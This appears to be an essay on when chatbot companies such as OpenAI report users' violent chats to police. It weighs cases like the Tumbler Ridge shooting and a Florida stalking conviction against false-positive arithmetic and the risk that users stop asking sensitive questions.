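In June 2025, OpenAI banned a Canadian user after its systems flagged violent chats. According to BingX's *OpenAI weighed police alert in June 2025 after flagged chats*, staff debated whether to tell the Canadian authorities and decided against it. The user, who was 18, later allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. OpenAI based the ban on what the user had already written, but reporting the user to the police would have required predicting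 what the user would do.

People know about this account because of what happened later, so the case alone doesn't show that OpenAI should report every such user. Suppose the company had banned a thousand users for similar chats, and one of them became a killer. Reporting all of them would have sent police to 999 people who weren't going to kill anybody. That might still be worth it, depending on what the police did when they arrived. OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers, which would settle much of the argument.

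In a later case, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story. In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup, and soon wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chats. By then he was also threatening her family.

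The file contained only his side of the conversation, so the police couldn't see ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read it still thought he was rehearsing a plan, not just venting. In the Korean report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 박 (2026) adds that he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, although his lawyer later said he owned none.

The police visited the woman, who had kept screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years of probation. This is a good model for using such a record, because the police treated the chats as a lead and confirmed the danger with the screenshots. They also didn't have to infer a propensity, since he had named the victim and described what he intended to do, although nobody can know whether he would have done it.

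Other companies also act on what their users write. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned the account of someone who used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms.

AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that chatbot companies have no clear legal duty under American law to report plans for violence. It also describes warnings from OpenAI's own employees that the company was failing to report violent users. Chatbot companies largely set their own thresholds for reporting and can change them.

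OpenAI seems to have become more willing to report people. It said in an October 30, 2026 post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The post doesn't break the figure down, and Rijo notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

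The same post says that ChatGPT will share risky information more cautiously with people whose recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI had explained earlier that such signs can be spread across separate conversations that each give only a hint. The scope of this record-based decision is fairly sensible, since the signs are recent and concern the same kind of harm. A cautious answer also does much less harm to an innocent person than a visit from the police. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence, so a teenager can't avoid them by behaving well.

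Police can also ask the company for chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, along with 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. The figures for the previous six months were 75, 224 and 10. OpenAI handed over data for 62 of those 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. The risk to any one user is tiny, but people may react more to news stories about arrests than to the odds, as they did in 2013, when hardly any Wikipedia reader had reason to expect trouble.

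### Harm prevented and questions not asked

Even good detection produces many mistakes when real threats are this rare. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot, and 500 of them tell it about real plans to hurt someone. If software flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, it will flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. If human reviewers then report 90% of the flagged dangerous people and only 1% of the flagged harmless ones to the police, that makes 405 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones.

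The reviewers in this example have to do their job very well, which is hard in a hurry. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Overworked reviewers may miss real threats and may also report people who were only angry.

Many people have good reasons to write about violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that users may be afraid or angry, or may be asking about history, politics or fiction. A woman who fears her former partner might ask how stalkers find people, and a man with violent thoughts that horrify him might ask how to get rid of them. If he decides that asking is too risky, he loses a chance to get help, and the company is less likely to notice if he gets worse.

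Little is known about the size of this effect on users of AI assistants. In a 2024 study, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 users and found that they weigh what they might reveal to a chatbot against how useful its answer would be. A sample that small can't show how often people keep quiet, or whether news about bans and police reports makes them do so more often. There seems to be no published equivalent of the Wikipedia study for chatbots. The rapid growth in AI use doesn't show that the effect is small, because total use can rise while people ask fewer questions about abuse or suicide.

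Invented numbers show why this gap matters. Suppose that police referrals save ten lives a year, and that fear of a referral leads one in a thousand of the 500 million users to withhold one question, for a total of 500,000 questions. If one in 50,000 of those questions would have led to help that saved a life, the policy loses as many lives as it saves. If only one in five million would have, the policy is clearly worth having. Nobody has measured the lives saved, the questions lost or the value of the answers.

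A company can reduce this self-censorship without knowing these numbers. If it reports only specific and imminent threats, says so plainly and keeps to that policy, a novelist or a frightened woman has less reason to hold back. Someone planning an attack also learns what the company reports, but he could already guess that it might report a murder plan, and the Florida man wrote his down anyway.

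OpenAI could also repeat Penney's study on its own logs by checking whether the number of questions about violence changed more after its post of October 30, 2026 than the number about cooking. The new limits on what ChatGPT will answer would complicate the comparison, since people also stop asking questions that a chatbot no longer answers. A better test would look at topics the limits don't cover but users might still be nervous about, such as drug use or an affair.
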